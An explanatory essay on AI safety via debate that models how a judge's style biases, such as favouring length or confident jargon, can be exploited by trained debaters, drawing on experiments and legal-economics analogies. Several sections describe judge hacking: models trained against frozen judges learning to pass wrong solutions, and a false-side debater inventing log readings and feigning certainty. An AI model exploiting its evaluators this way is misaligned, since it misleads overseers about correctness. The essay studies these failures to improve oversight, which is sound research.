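# How Competing Debaters Can Turn a Judge's Neutral Bias into a Bias Against the Truth

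## How AI debate works and why a biased judge matters

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence on questions too hard for the supervisor. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted to address a limit of an existing approach, in which people rate an AI's behavior and training pushes the AI toward behavior they rate highly. This works for teaching a robot to do a backflip, because anyone can see whether the robot landed it, but it fails when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. A second AI, as capable as the first, might notice the flaw, and debate gives it a reason to point it out.

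### The game

In the 2018 proposal a debate goes through five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater does best by making its own victory as likely as possible.

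Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge, who had forgotten about the passport, now leans toward Alaska. Bob then points out that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater follows the one line of argument it expects to win instead of listing every consideration, such as beaches, prices and weather. If both debaters are strong, the result of that line is also evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue. Similarly, watching two masters play a single game of Go gives a beginner evidence about the moves they didn't play.

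In the mathematical model of debate, the judge is a computer program H that runs in a reasonable time and returns yes or no. Working alone on a question q, the judge can compute only H(q). If Alice can supply a supporting statement x, the judge can confirm answers of the form ∃x. H(q, x), meaning that some x makes H return yes. If Bob can then reply with any statement y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y), and Alice wins only if she has a statement for which H returns yes whatever Bob replies. Irving and colleagues show that with enough turns, perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the time needed is astronomical.

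Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names that half. She splits that half again, he picks again, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge needs only addition, subtraction and one primality test. But the theorem lets the mathematician choose a judge that suits the problem. With a different judge, perfect play leads to whatever answer that judge's habits favor.

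Whether the method works with people and ordinary language therefore depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing only its own. For example, if Alice lies and Bob can easily refute her, she loses and would have done better with the truth, so that pair of strategies is not an equilibrium. Reaching an honest equilibrium is a further problem, because two debaters that have become honest might forget how to refute lies, which would make lying advantageous again for a while. A refutation also hurts the liar's chances only if the judge recognizes it as a refutation.

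Under the original rules, each debater chooses its own answer, so neither has to defend a false one. Many experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so that researchers can count how often the correct answer wins. The debater with the correct answer is the true side and its opponent is the false side, regardless of what either says during the debate.

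Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment of this kind. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge, a simple image classifier, could not see. One program named the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They then took turns choosing pixels to reveal, six in all, and could not misreport them. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen in debate, even though the false side was counted as the winner if any of the nine possible wrong digits fooled the judge.

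The lies that still succeeded in debate clustered on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the judge's mistakes with random pixels were fairly scattered. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels containing some ink. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 would be a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the honest program could not show one. Although the rule was the same for both programs, it put the honest one at a disadvantage in those games.

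### The verdict as a reward

Debate is meant for training, where the judge's decision serves directly as the reward. After training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the first debater's opening answer and discard the rest of the debate, as they explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 post about work at Google DeepMind.

AI debaters are usually trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system produces many outputs, each is scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the score is a judge's verdict, training reinforces whatever persuaded the judge, whether or not it was evidence.

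Best-of-N selection is a substitute for reinforcement learning that takes less compute. The system drafts N speeches, and the experimenter keeps the one that the judge, or a model standing in for the judge, rates highest. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* treats this as a preview of reinforcement learning, although selection leaves the system unchanged and can only pick among speeches the system already produces.

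Both methods apply optimization pressure, meaning how strongly selection or training pushes debaters toward winning. With best-of-N, the experimenter can increase this pressure by raising N. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the most persuasive of sixteen drafts in the main comparison of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

The experiments also use consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The judge can question the AI but hears no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings. Comparing it with debate measures what the opponent adds.

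In the proposer–critic form of debate, one system proposes an answer and the other is rewarded when the judge rejects it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the DeepMind post, uses this form. The proposer's reward is r, the share of the judge's eight votes that it wins, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If the proposer wins six votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

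None of these arrangements directly rewards honesty. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that their critic may lie, and compare it to an attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. Irving and colleagues admitted in 2018 that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They considered giving both debaters an extra reward for acting honestly and found that this made things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty on which to base the reward, and two debaters who share a reward could agree on the same lie. The design relies instead on each debater's interest in exposing the other.

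That leaves the judge as the weak point. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. The danger is greatest when the judge is frozen, meaning that nobody updates it while the debaters train against it, because any weakness they find stays unfixed. Even a judge that rarely errs can be vulnerable. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, Irving considers a judge who is wrong on only a small fraction of the questions people normally meet. Trained debaters might steer toward strange questions that the judge mostly gets wrong. The judge's accuracy on ordinary questions would then be a poor guide to its accuracy in those debates.

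### What debate amplifies

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier of the judge. If a judge holds a prejudice but drops it when someone exposes it, an honest debater has an incentive to expose it, and the verdicts may be less biased than those the judge would have reached alone. If the judge instead readily accepts statements that reinforce the prejudice and resists evidence against it, the winning strategy is to reinforce it, and the best debater may be one that wins with convincing but wrong arguments.

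If this picture is right, debate corrects a judge's weaknesses when the judge's ability is above some threshold and amplifies them when it is below. Irving and Askell call this threshold "only intuition" and note that the intuition could mislead. The region between success and failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They did not know whether people are above or below the threshold.

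Experiments from 2026 support the idea in part. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy in code, logic and math when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability. Kenton and colleagues summarize a related finding from the same group that, without training, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the gap between judge and critic matters, as well as the judge's own level.

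The results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) are harder to place on a single scale of ability. People answered questions about little-known scientific and technical developments before and after a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The two models started with almost the same accuracy, so their prior knowledge of the answers does not explain why they moved in opposite directions. Irving and Askell (2019) had already distinguished skill at judging arguments from knowledge of the subject.

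A judge's taste in speeches is a different weakness from ignorance or prejudice about the subject. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to exploit such weaknesses. They took AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits and rewrote one side's speeches so that they were longer, used more jargon, or relied on first impressions or logical fallacies. Each of 369 people then judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

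The estimate should be read with caution because no single technique had a statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so the estimate covers techniques picked because they seemed likely to work. They rewrote arguments for the true side and the false side equally often. This is the right design for measuring whether a style sways judges, but it doesn't show which side would use the style more if debaters could choose.

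### The question in one short debate

Suppose a bakery's bread came out flat on Tuesday and the owner wants to know why. Two AI systems have read the bakery's log, but the owner, who is the judge, has not. The correct answer is that the yeast was old.

The true side says the yeast was probably to blame. The packet was two months past its date, and according to the log the dough was still flat when it went into the oven. The kitchen was cold that morning and that may have played a part, so the true side puts the chance that it was the yeast at four in five.

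The false side spends five paragraphs blaming the oven. It explains how heat drives the last expansion of a loaf and how a worn thermostat drifts. It also claims that this make of oven is notorious for the fault, that the six o'clock reading was thirty degrees low, and that the cause is certain. The log contains no such reading, and the false side also made up the oven's reputation.

The dough was flat before it went into the oven, so a cold oven cannot be the cause. But this owner mistakes length for thoroughness and certainty for knowledge, and so accepts the oven explanation.

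The owner favors long, confident arguments and has no prejudice about yeast or ovens, so five confident paragraphs about yeast would have pleased her just as much. The true side could overcome its disadvantage by writing more and sounding surer, but it has already used the two good facts about the yeast in the log, and its doubt about the cold kitchen is real. A debater that says only what it believes, with the confidence it has, can pad its speech, but it cannot invent a thermostat reading or claim to be certain. Does a bias unrelated to the truth still hurt both sides equally when only one of them is free to say false things?

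## What it means for a bias to be independent of the truth

A short formula can stand in for the bakery owner. The probability that she picks the true side is

σ(d + β(x_T − x_F)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x_T and x_F are the amounts of some style feature in the true and false sides' speeches. For the owner, the feature might be length, counted in hundreds of words. The bias β is how much each extra unit of the feature helps the side that shows it, so a judge with β = 0 ignores the feature. The substance margin d is the true side's advantage when both sides show equal amounts of the feature. It includes everything else that influences this judge, including how well she follows the evidence, and it is negative if the false case looks better to her. The logistic function σ turns the total into the true side's probability of winning. A total of 0 means even odds, and each additional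 point multiplies the true side's odds by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose that d = 1 and β = 0.5 per hundred words:

| Difference in length | Total | Chance that the true side wins |
|---|---|---|
| True side 300 words longer | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 92% |
| Equal lengths | 1 | 73% |
| False side 200 words longer | 1 − 1 = 0 | 50% |
| False side 300 words longer | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 38% |

The true side has the better case in every row, but it is no longer more likely to win once the false side's case is longer by d/β, which is 200 words here.

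*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) fitted a formula of this kind to real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and choose the better one. The difference in strength between the two models takes the place of d, and the style terms cover length and formatting such as headers and lists. Length had the largest effect of the style terms. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose in the ranking.

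Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. Answers of 520 and 500 words then differ by 0.02, and answers of 40 and 20 words by 0.33, although the gap is 20 words both times. Giving each extra hundred words a fixed value is therefore a simplification, and a poor one for very short or very long speeches.

A harder problem is that we cannot separate β from d using votes alone. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be right more often, so a preference for long answers could partly be a preference for good ones. Li and colleagues give this example, and Arena's *sentiment control*, which extends the method to positive tone, comes with the same caveat. To measure β cleanly, an experimenter has to control which answers get the style.

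### Three claims about the same bias

People who call a bias "unrelated to the truth" may mean any of three things:

1. The judge's rule is even-handed. A hundred extra words are worth 0.5 to whichever side writes them. This is a truth-independent bias, and it is a fact about the judge alone.
2. Style is balanced on ordinary texts. In speeches that nobody has optimized, the style term β(x_T − x_F) helps the true side as often and as much as it helps the false side.
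3. Style is balanced on the texts that trained debaters produce.

The formula treats both sides evenly because it multiplies both lengths by the same β. If the two sides traded lengths, the style term would change sign and keep its size. But the formula does not restrict the lengths, which depend on what the debaters can write and what they gain by writing it.

Suppose that in ordinary debates each side is 300 words longer half the time. The true side wins 92% of the debates in which it has the longer speech and 38% of the others, or 65% overall. This is 8 percentage points lower than with equal lengths, but the owner still picks the truth more often than not. The owner will do so under any balanced spread of lengths, as long as d is positive. For every debate in which style adds some amount u to the true side's total, there is another in which it subtracts u, and σ(d + u) + σ(d − u) is greater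 than 1.

Now suppose that training makes the false side's argument 300 words longer than the true side's in every debate. The true side then wins 38% of the time. The owner's β and d have not changed, and her rule still has no prejudice against true answers. Yet her errors have become truth-correlated, because the extra words that mislead her now always come from the false side. So neither an even-handed rule nor balance on ordinary texts guarantees balance after training.

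An even-handed rule does not guarantee balance on ordinary texts either. If correct explanations are usually longer, as in the example of worked steps, a preference for length makes the judge more accurate. A researcher who tested her on ordinary speeches might well decide not to correct this preference, and debaters could then learn to exploit it.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with those the same judge would give if both sides were equal in style helps show which of the claims holds. Counting errors can't settle this, because when one side is right and the other wrong, every error is a win for the false side, even if the judge flips a coin.

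A judge's errors are similarly easy to misread in the proposer–critic form, where the judge can err by accepting a wrong proposal or rejecting a correct one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that wrongful acceptances made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of 20 experimental conditions. A judge inclined to accept any proposal, right or wrong, would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't by itself show a bias toward falsehood.

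### Ordinary texts and the ones debaters induce

Irving's warning about strange questions, in the 2025 post from UK AISI, depends on a similar distinction between two distributions. The natural distribution is the mix of questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution is the mix that trained debaters put to the judge. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but this limits their errors only on the distribution used to measure ε.

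Suppose ε is 1% on the natural distribution. If training makes no question more than five times as common as before, the judge errs on at most 5% of the new mix. If training can make some questions a hundred times as common, the bound rises to 100% and no longer limits the judge's error rate.

Irving notes that researchers can observe the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. In both cases, they still have to assume how often the judge errs. In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε for questions that have no answer key. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers to compare against.

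A style bias can become harmful even if the questions stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes "transport failure", in which a new system answers the same prompts in a different style, and the judge's preferences about style or length affect how it scores the answers. A given score then no longer indicates the same quality. The paper proposes collecting trusted ratings for some of the new system's answers and checking whether the quality predicted from the judge's scores is wrong on average. Passing this check before training does not guarantee passing it afterward, so someone has to repeat it on the new texts.

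Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how large such a change can be, using one AI system and no opponent. Small language models attempted school math problems and were rewarded by a judge model that stayed fixed throughout training. The judge saw each problem and solution but no reference answer. Before training, Wang set the passing score so that the judge would accept 80% of correct solutions. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and a half-billion-parameter solver, the share of wrong solutions that passed rose from 27% at the start to 86% late in training. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter judge and the same solver, it rose from 16% to 47%.

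The judges had not changed and the problems came from the same pool, so the difference came from the solutions, which had not become more correct. On problems kept out of training, the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25% with the smaller judge and stayed at 33% with the larger one. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution in which every step is right until the last line, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

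Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern when models trained against their own judgments. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this, which is that optimization pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

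These experiments are good evidence that a judge's error rate before training is a poor guide to its error rate afterward. They are weaker evidence about debate, where an opponent could have pointed out that 5, 8 and 28 add up to 41. They also don't show that length in particular misled the judge. In the one set of runs where Wang compares them, wrong solutions that fooled the judge were about as long as those that did not, at 186 tokens (word fragments) against 183.

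### An experiment that assigned the style

The detective study by Liu and colleagues (Brown University, October 2026) has two sides, one accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect, and the experimenters decided which side used a stylistic technique. They built 68 debates from four stories. Each story had one unaltered debate and sixteen altered ones, because the experimenters gave each of four techniques to each side in two versions.

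Each debate had six speeches, in which each side recounted the case, accused its suspect and gave a rebuttal. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's accusation and rebuttal and left the other four speeches unchanged. The 369 participants read a debate without seeing the story behind it and could earn a 50-cent bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit.

| Technique | What the altered side did | Shift toward that side, in points | 95% interval |
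|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Added a second reason, with supporting facts | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one chosen fact as the point of reference | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Put ordinary facts into legal or forensic language | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Used a faulty argument, such as a false dilemma | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four pooled | | +8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

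Only about 75 people judged each technique, so the interval for each is wide and includes zero. Verbosity came closest to significance (p = 0.052, or 0.209 after correction for testing four techniques). Its effect is also the hardest to interpret, because the longer speech contained an extra reason and extra facts. Some readers may have been responding to that evidence, in which case part of the 11.1 points should be counted in d.

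The pooled shift combines debates in which the true side had the altered speeches with debates in which the false side had them. Liu and colleagues do not report human accuracy for each group, but it can be calculated from the counts in their appendices. Participants were correct about 60% of the time when the true side had the altered speeches and about 43% of the time when the false side had them, compared with 51% in the unaltered debates. The techniques therefore raised accuracy by about 9 points or lowered it by about 8, depending on which side had them.

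An even-handed rule would produce this result, but this is far from proof of one, because only 72 people judged unaltered debates. Although the two shifts are almost equal in size, the 95% margin on the difference between them is roughly 25 points in either direction, so the techniques could be much more useful to one side without this study detecting it.

Liu and colleagues also had six AI judges evaluate the debates. These judges were right 78% of the time when the true side had the technique, 28% when the false side had it, and 54% in the unaltered debates. Selection accounts for some of the gap, because the researchers used the same six judges to choose the altered debates and discarded any debate that moved one of them away from the altered side.

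Another result is consistent with the bias being independent of the truth. Of the 297 people who judged altered debates, 88 correctly named the altered side afterward. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, but they were hardly more accurate (52% against 51%). The altered side was correct in half of the debates, so distrusting it did as much harm as good. If only debaters arguing for the false side had used these techniques, the same distrust would have made people more accurate.

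Speaking order may be an easier bias to manage. In the unaltered debates, people were right 75% of the time when the true side spoke first and 32% of the time when it spoke second. But the true side spoke first in the same two stories throughout, so those stories may have been easier. If the effect is real, choosing the first speaker by coin toss would keep it balanced regardless of what the debaters learned. A coin toss can't do the same for length, because the debaters write the speeches.

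### Why assigned style cannot settle the question

Liu and colleagues balanced style by design, so their data cannot show whether it would stay balanced after training or, if not, which side it would favor. The same participants would be right about 60% of the time if only true debaters used these techniques and about 43% of the time if only false debaters did.

Several other features of the design kept the sides equal. The instructions forbade both debaters from inventing facts or changing how certain their claims were. The false side in the bakery debate would have broken both rules, since it made up a thermostat reading and claimed to be certain. Both sides also argued from the same number of reasons, except in the verbosity debates, where the researchers gave one side an extra reason, choosing the true side and the false side equally often.

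The side arguing for the true answer was not required to be honest either. It misrepresented the opponent's argument when assigned to do so. The study therefore shows what happens when an advocate of the right answer uses a misleading technique, but not whether an honest advocate would use one. The opponents could not object because their speeches had been written for the unaltered debate.

Finally, the debaters were not trained, and Liu and colleagues state that they did not study whether such strategies emerge through training. Irving and Askell had warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that an experiment with debaters picked at random might lead researchers to conclude that honesty wins and miss that more practiced debaters would learn to lie successfully. They also left open the possibility that practice would teach debaters to help the judge.

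On the formula's scale, having one of the techniques was worth about 0.37 to a debater, much less than the 1.5 that 300 extra words were worth in the bakery example. With a substance margin of 1, a push of 0.37 toward the false side would lower the true side's chance of winning only from 73% to 65%. Accuracy fell below half in the detective debates because the participants were barely better than chance to begin with. It would take a much stronger push than this study found to make a judge who can follow the evidence wrong more often than right, and that push would have to come mostly from the false side.

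## When equal access cancels a bias and when unequal access reverses the verdict

In the detective study, the experimenters decided which side would use a stylistic technique. Suppose instead that each debater chooses how much of a style feature to use, knowing that the judge likes it. Whether the judge's bias then changes the verdict depends on how easily each side can use the feature.

One addition to the bakery owner's formula shows this. The true side's chance of winning is still σ(z), where z = d + β(x_T − x_F) is the total margin. Here x counts only the style a debater adds on purpose, such as padding. Adding an amount x takes effort kx²/2, so each further unit is harder to add than the one before. The value of k is k_T for the true side and k_F for the false side. Effort is measured on the same scale as the chance of winning, so a debater would put in 0.1 of effort to gain anything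 more than 10 percentage points. Each debater picks the x that maximizes its chance of winning minus its effort.

The model is an illustration and does not describe any trained system. An AI debater rewarded only for the verdict is not penalized for a long speech, so k stands for whatever else limits the style it can produce, such as the training needed to learn it, a shortage of things to say, or a rule against claiming more than it believes. The values of k below do not come from an experiment.

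### Why equal costs cancel the bias

A debater should keep adding style until the next bit costs as much as it gains. For the true side, one more unit raises the margin by β, and the margin raises the chance of winning at the rate σ′(z), the slope of the logistic curve. The gain is therefore βσ′(z) per unit. The cost of one more unit is k_T·x_T. The two are equal when

x_T = βσ′(z)/k_T.

The false side wins with probability 1 − σ(z), and its style lowers z at the same rate at which the true side's style raises it. It also gains βσ′(z) per unit, so

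x_F = βσ′(z)/k_F.

The slope is the same in both lines because one debater's gain is the other's loss. So if k_T = k_F, both choose the same amount of style, the style term is zero, and z = d. The judge then reaches the same verdict she would have reached with no taste for style.

In this model, the debater with the weaker case doesn't work harder on style to make up for it. The slope is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.045 at a margin of 3, where the true side wins 95% of the time. At that margin, extra style is unlikely to change the outcome for either side, so both cut back equally. The cancellation holds however strong or weak the true side's case is.

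Let one unit of style be 200 words, so that the owner's bias of 0.5 per hundred words becomes β = 1. Let the substance margin d be 0.8, which gives the true side a 69% chance of winning when styles are equal. If k = 1 for both sides, each adds about 43 words and the true side wins 69% of the time. If k falls to 0.2 for both, each adds about 214 words, so the owner has more to read, but the true side still wins 69% of the time.

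This result doesn't depend much on the logistic curve or the exact cost formula. Any smooth curve that depends only on the margin gives both sides the same gain from a unit of style, so they choose the same amount if they share a cost curve that grows steadily steeper. Li and colleagues' measure of length in Chatbot Arena, which divides the difference in length by the combined length, also leads to equal lengths when costs are equal.

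The cancellation depends on style adding to the margin separately from the evidence. If fluency made good evidence more persuasive and did little for bad evidence, the side with better evidence would gain more from it, and the two debaters would no longer use equal amounts even if they found it equally hard to produce.

### When style is cheaper for the false side

With unequal costs, putting the two choices back into the formula for the margin gives

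z = d − β²σ′(z)(1/k_F − 1/k_T).

The margin z appears on both sides of the equation because the amount of style and the closeness of the contest depend on each other. Trial and error is enough to solve it.

If β stays at 1 and d at 0.8, but k_T = 1 and k_F = 0.2, the false side uses five times as much style as the true side, and the equation becomes z = 0.8 − 4σ′(z). The solution is a margin of about −0.19, at which the true side adds about 50 words and the false side about 248. The false side's extra words are worth 0.99, which outweighs the true side's 0.8 advantage. The true side's chance of winning falls from 69% to about 45%, even though the owner would reward either side equally for the same number of words.

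The two sides have even chances when z = 0, where the slope is 1/4. The false side therefore becomes the favorite when

d < (β²/4)(1/k_F − 1/k_T).

In the example the right-hand side is 1, so a substance margin of 0.8 is too small to keep the true side ahead. The true side's chance falls mostly because the false side can add style easily, rather than because the true side holds back. If the true side could add no style at all, its chance would fall only a little further, to 40%.

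These formulas are safe to use when each debater's cost k is above about 0.096β², where 0.096 is the fastest rate at which the slope of the logistic curve changes. Each debater then has one best reply to anything its opponent does, and there is exactly one equilibrium. If k is lower, the gain from extra style can grow faster than its cost, and a debater that seems to have found its best amount might do better with a very different amount. In the example, the smaller cost is 0.2 and the limit is 0.096, so the formulas apply.

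The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. In the last column, style always takes the false side a fifth as much effort as it takes the true side.

| Case | True side wins, equal costs | True side wins, unequal costs |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.8, β = 1, costs 1 and 0.2 | 69% | 45% |
| Better case for the truth, d = 1.5 | 82% | 64% |
| Much better case, d = 3 | 95% | 94% |
| Half the bias, β = 0.5 | 69% | 64% |
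| Larger bias, β = 1.4 | 69% | 30% |
| Costs ten times as high, 10 and 2 | 69% | 67% |
| Costs half as high, 0.5 and 0.1 | 69% | 30% |

Unequal access does little harm when the judge can plainly see who is right. Extra style then barely helps either debater, so the false side hardly uses its advantage. Most of the harm occurs on close questions, where the judge only partly follows the evidence.

The damage grows roughly with the square of the bias because β has two effects. A judge who favors length more strongly gives debaters a reason to write more, which widens the gap between a side that can pad with little effort and one that can't. She also gives every word of that gap more weight. Halving β cuts the false side's gain from style to about a quarter, from 0.99 to 0.23, and the margin the true side needs to remain the favorite to exactly a quarter, from 1 to 0.25. If the model is roughly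 right, partly correcting a judge's bias reduces the damage more than proportionally.

The last two rows concern optimization pressure. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, a paper on the economics of lawsuits, point out that higher costs act much like lower stakes. In this model, doubling the reward for winning has exactly the same effect as halving both costs. Stronger pressure does no harm while costs are equal. But when style costs the false side less, the true side's chance of winning drops from 67% under weak pressure to 45% and then 30% as pressure increases, even though the ratio between the costs stays the same. An experimenter who tested the judge only under weak pressure would see a loss of two percentage points and might reasonably ignore it.

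A more consistent judge can also make things worse. *Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) derives formulas of this general type from how an audience weighs evidence. If the audience applies a fixed cutoff and the competitors know its prior beliefs exactly, whoever brings enough evidence is certain to win. Verdicts look random to the competitors only because they are unsure about the audience. Debaters trained for a long time against a frozen judge may be much less unsure about the judge.

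In the debate formula, greater predictability multiplies d and β by the same factor. A factor of 1.4 raises the true side's chance from 69% to 75% when costs are equal. When the true side's cost is 1 and the false side's is 0.2, the same change lowers it from 45% to 34%. The judge follows the evidence more reliably, but she also rewards style more reliably, and the false side can supply style at a lower cost.

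### When style becomes a sign of truth

The model also allows style to be easier for the true side. If the values are swapped, so that k_T = 0.2 and k_F = 1, the true side uses five times as much style as the false side and wins 81% of the time instead of 69%. It remains the favorite even when its case looks worse to the judge, as long as d is above −1. Her preference for length makes her more accurate here because the true side now gives the longer speech.

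The economist Michael Spence described the underlying condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. The degree distinguishes able applicants only if they can earn it with less effort than others. If it took everyone the same effort, everyone would have the same reason to get it, and employers could learn nothing about ability from it. Similarly, style in a debate is a sign of truth only if the side that is right can produce it more easily.

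The cost of legal evidence can work this way. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, models a regulator who bases a fine on evidence that costs more or less to produce depending on how the accused behaved. For example, a bus company that inspected its brakes every month can cheaply hand over the records, while one that skipped the inspections would have to forge them. Such evidence can encourage good behavior even if some of it can be faked, as long as faking it costs more.

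Skaperdas and Vaidya also assume, in their main case, that the side with the truth gets stronger evidence for the same money. They add that this is not always so, since people with asbestos-related illness can find it hard to prove that asbestos caused it. Which side has the cheaper evidence can therefore vary with the kind of dispute, and the same may be true of style.

Spence's employers learn from experience, so if degrees stopped correlating with ability, they would eventually stop paying extra for them. The model's judge has a fixed β and does not learn, like a frozen judge during training. She would therefore keep favoring length, a preference that was justified for ordinary texts, even after training made length easier for the false side.

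### What a word limit does to an equal contest

Even with equal access, style can do harm by taking the place of evidence. Suppose both debaters have the same word limit and each uses two thirds of it on style. The effects of style cancel, but each side has only a third of its words left for substance. If d shrinks in proportion, it falls from 0.8 to 0.27, and the true side's chance of winning falls from 69% to 57%.

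The true side would prefer that neither debater spent words on style. But if a word of style moves the judge more than a word of evidence, a debater that gives up style on its own loses more than it gains. The false side has no reason to stop either, since the judge sees less of the evidence against it when both use style.

When d shrinks in proportion, the true side's chance of winning moves toward 50% but never crosses it. This helps the true side if the judge finds the false case more convincing at first. For example, shrinking d from −0.8 to −0.27 raises the true side's chance from 31% to 43%. But when the true side starts ahead, a smaller lead is easier to overtake. With β = 1 and k_T = 1, the false side becomes the favorite when k_F is below about 0.24 if the true side's lead is 0.8, and below about 0.48 if the lead is 0.27.

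The assumption that d shrinks in proportion is convenient, but it may favor the truth too much. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey analyze debates in which the pieces of evidence are independent. The judge adds up their strengths on the same scale as z, and each debater presents its strongest pieces first.

Suppose the true side has nine facts worth 0.5 each, and the false side has three worth 1 each. With nine turns apiece, the true side scores 4.5 against 3, and the judge ends up 82% confident in the truth. If both sides use six of their nine turns for style, each has three left for facts. The true side then scores 1.5 against 3, and the judge's confidence in the truth drops to 18%. Equal use of style reverses the verdict because it leaves fewer turns for facts, which hurts a case built on many small facts more than one built on a few striking ones.

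### Why costs decide court cases too

Economists have studied the same problem in lawsuits, where the parties spend money on persuading a court. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (2001), Hirshleifer and Osborne make the plaintiff's success depend on the defendant's true degree of fault F and on the efforts x and y of the plaintiff and the defendant. Osório and Luppi write the formula out as

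p = F·x^α / (F·x^α + (1 − F)·y^α).

If both sides make the same effort, the plaintiff's success p equals the defendant's degree of fault F, an outcome Hirshleifer and Osborne call justice. The exponent α, the decisiveness of effort, is how strongly a difference in effort affects the result. In their theory, whether the parties get justice depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault.

Unequal costs matter more when α is larger. Suppose both parties have the same amount at stake and each pays a constant price per unit of effort. If the prices are equal, the efforts are equal and p = F. If a unit costs the plaintiff four times as much, the plaintiff buys a quarter as much effort as the defendant. With F = 0.7 and α = 0.5, the plaintiff's chance of success falls from 70% to 54%. With α = 1 it falls to 37%, so the party with the better claim will probably lose.

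This formula closely resembles the one for the bakery owner, with the logarithm of F/(1 − F) corresponding to d and α to β. The main difference is that the court responds to the ratio of the efforts, whereas the owner responds to the difference in words. Osório and Luppi mention a logistic version by Hirshleifer that depends on the difference in efforts, and say that researchers have not applied it to lawsuits because it has to be solved numerically.

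The choice between ratio and difference affects how far to trust the debate model. In both versions, equal access cancels the bias and sufficiently unequal access reverses the verdict. But when only the ratio counts, the damage grows in proportion to α rather than α², and making effort easier for both parties changes nothing. The square law and the harm from stronger optimization pressure therefore depend on a judge who responds to absolute amounts of style. Li and colleagues' relative measure of length is closer to the ratio version, and it limits the gain from being longer to at most β.

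Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, each party buys estimates of the plaintiff's harm from independent experts, one at a time, and shows the court only the most favorable. The court gives the two estimates equal weight and awards their average.

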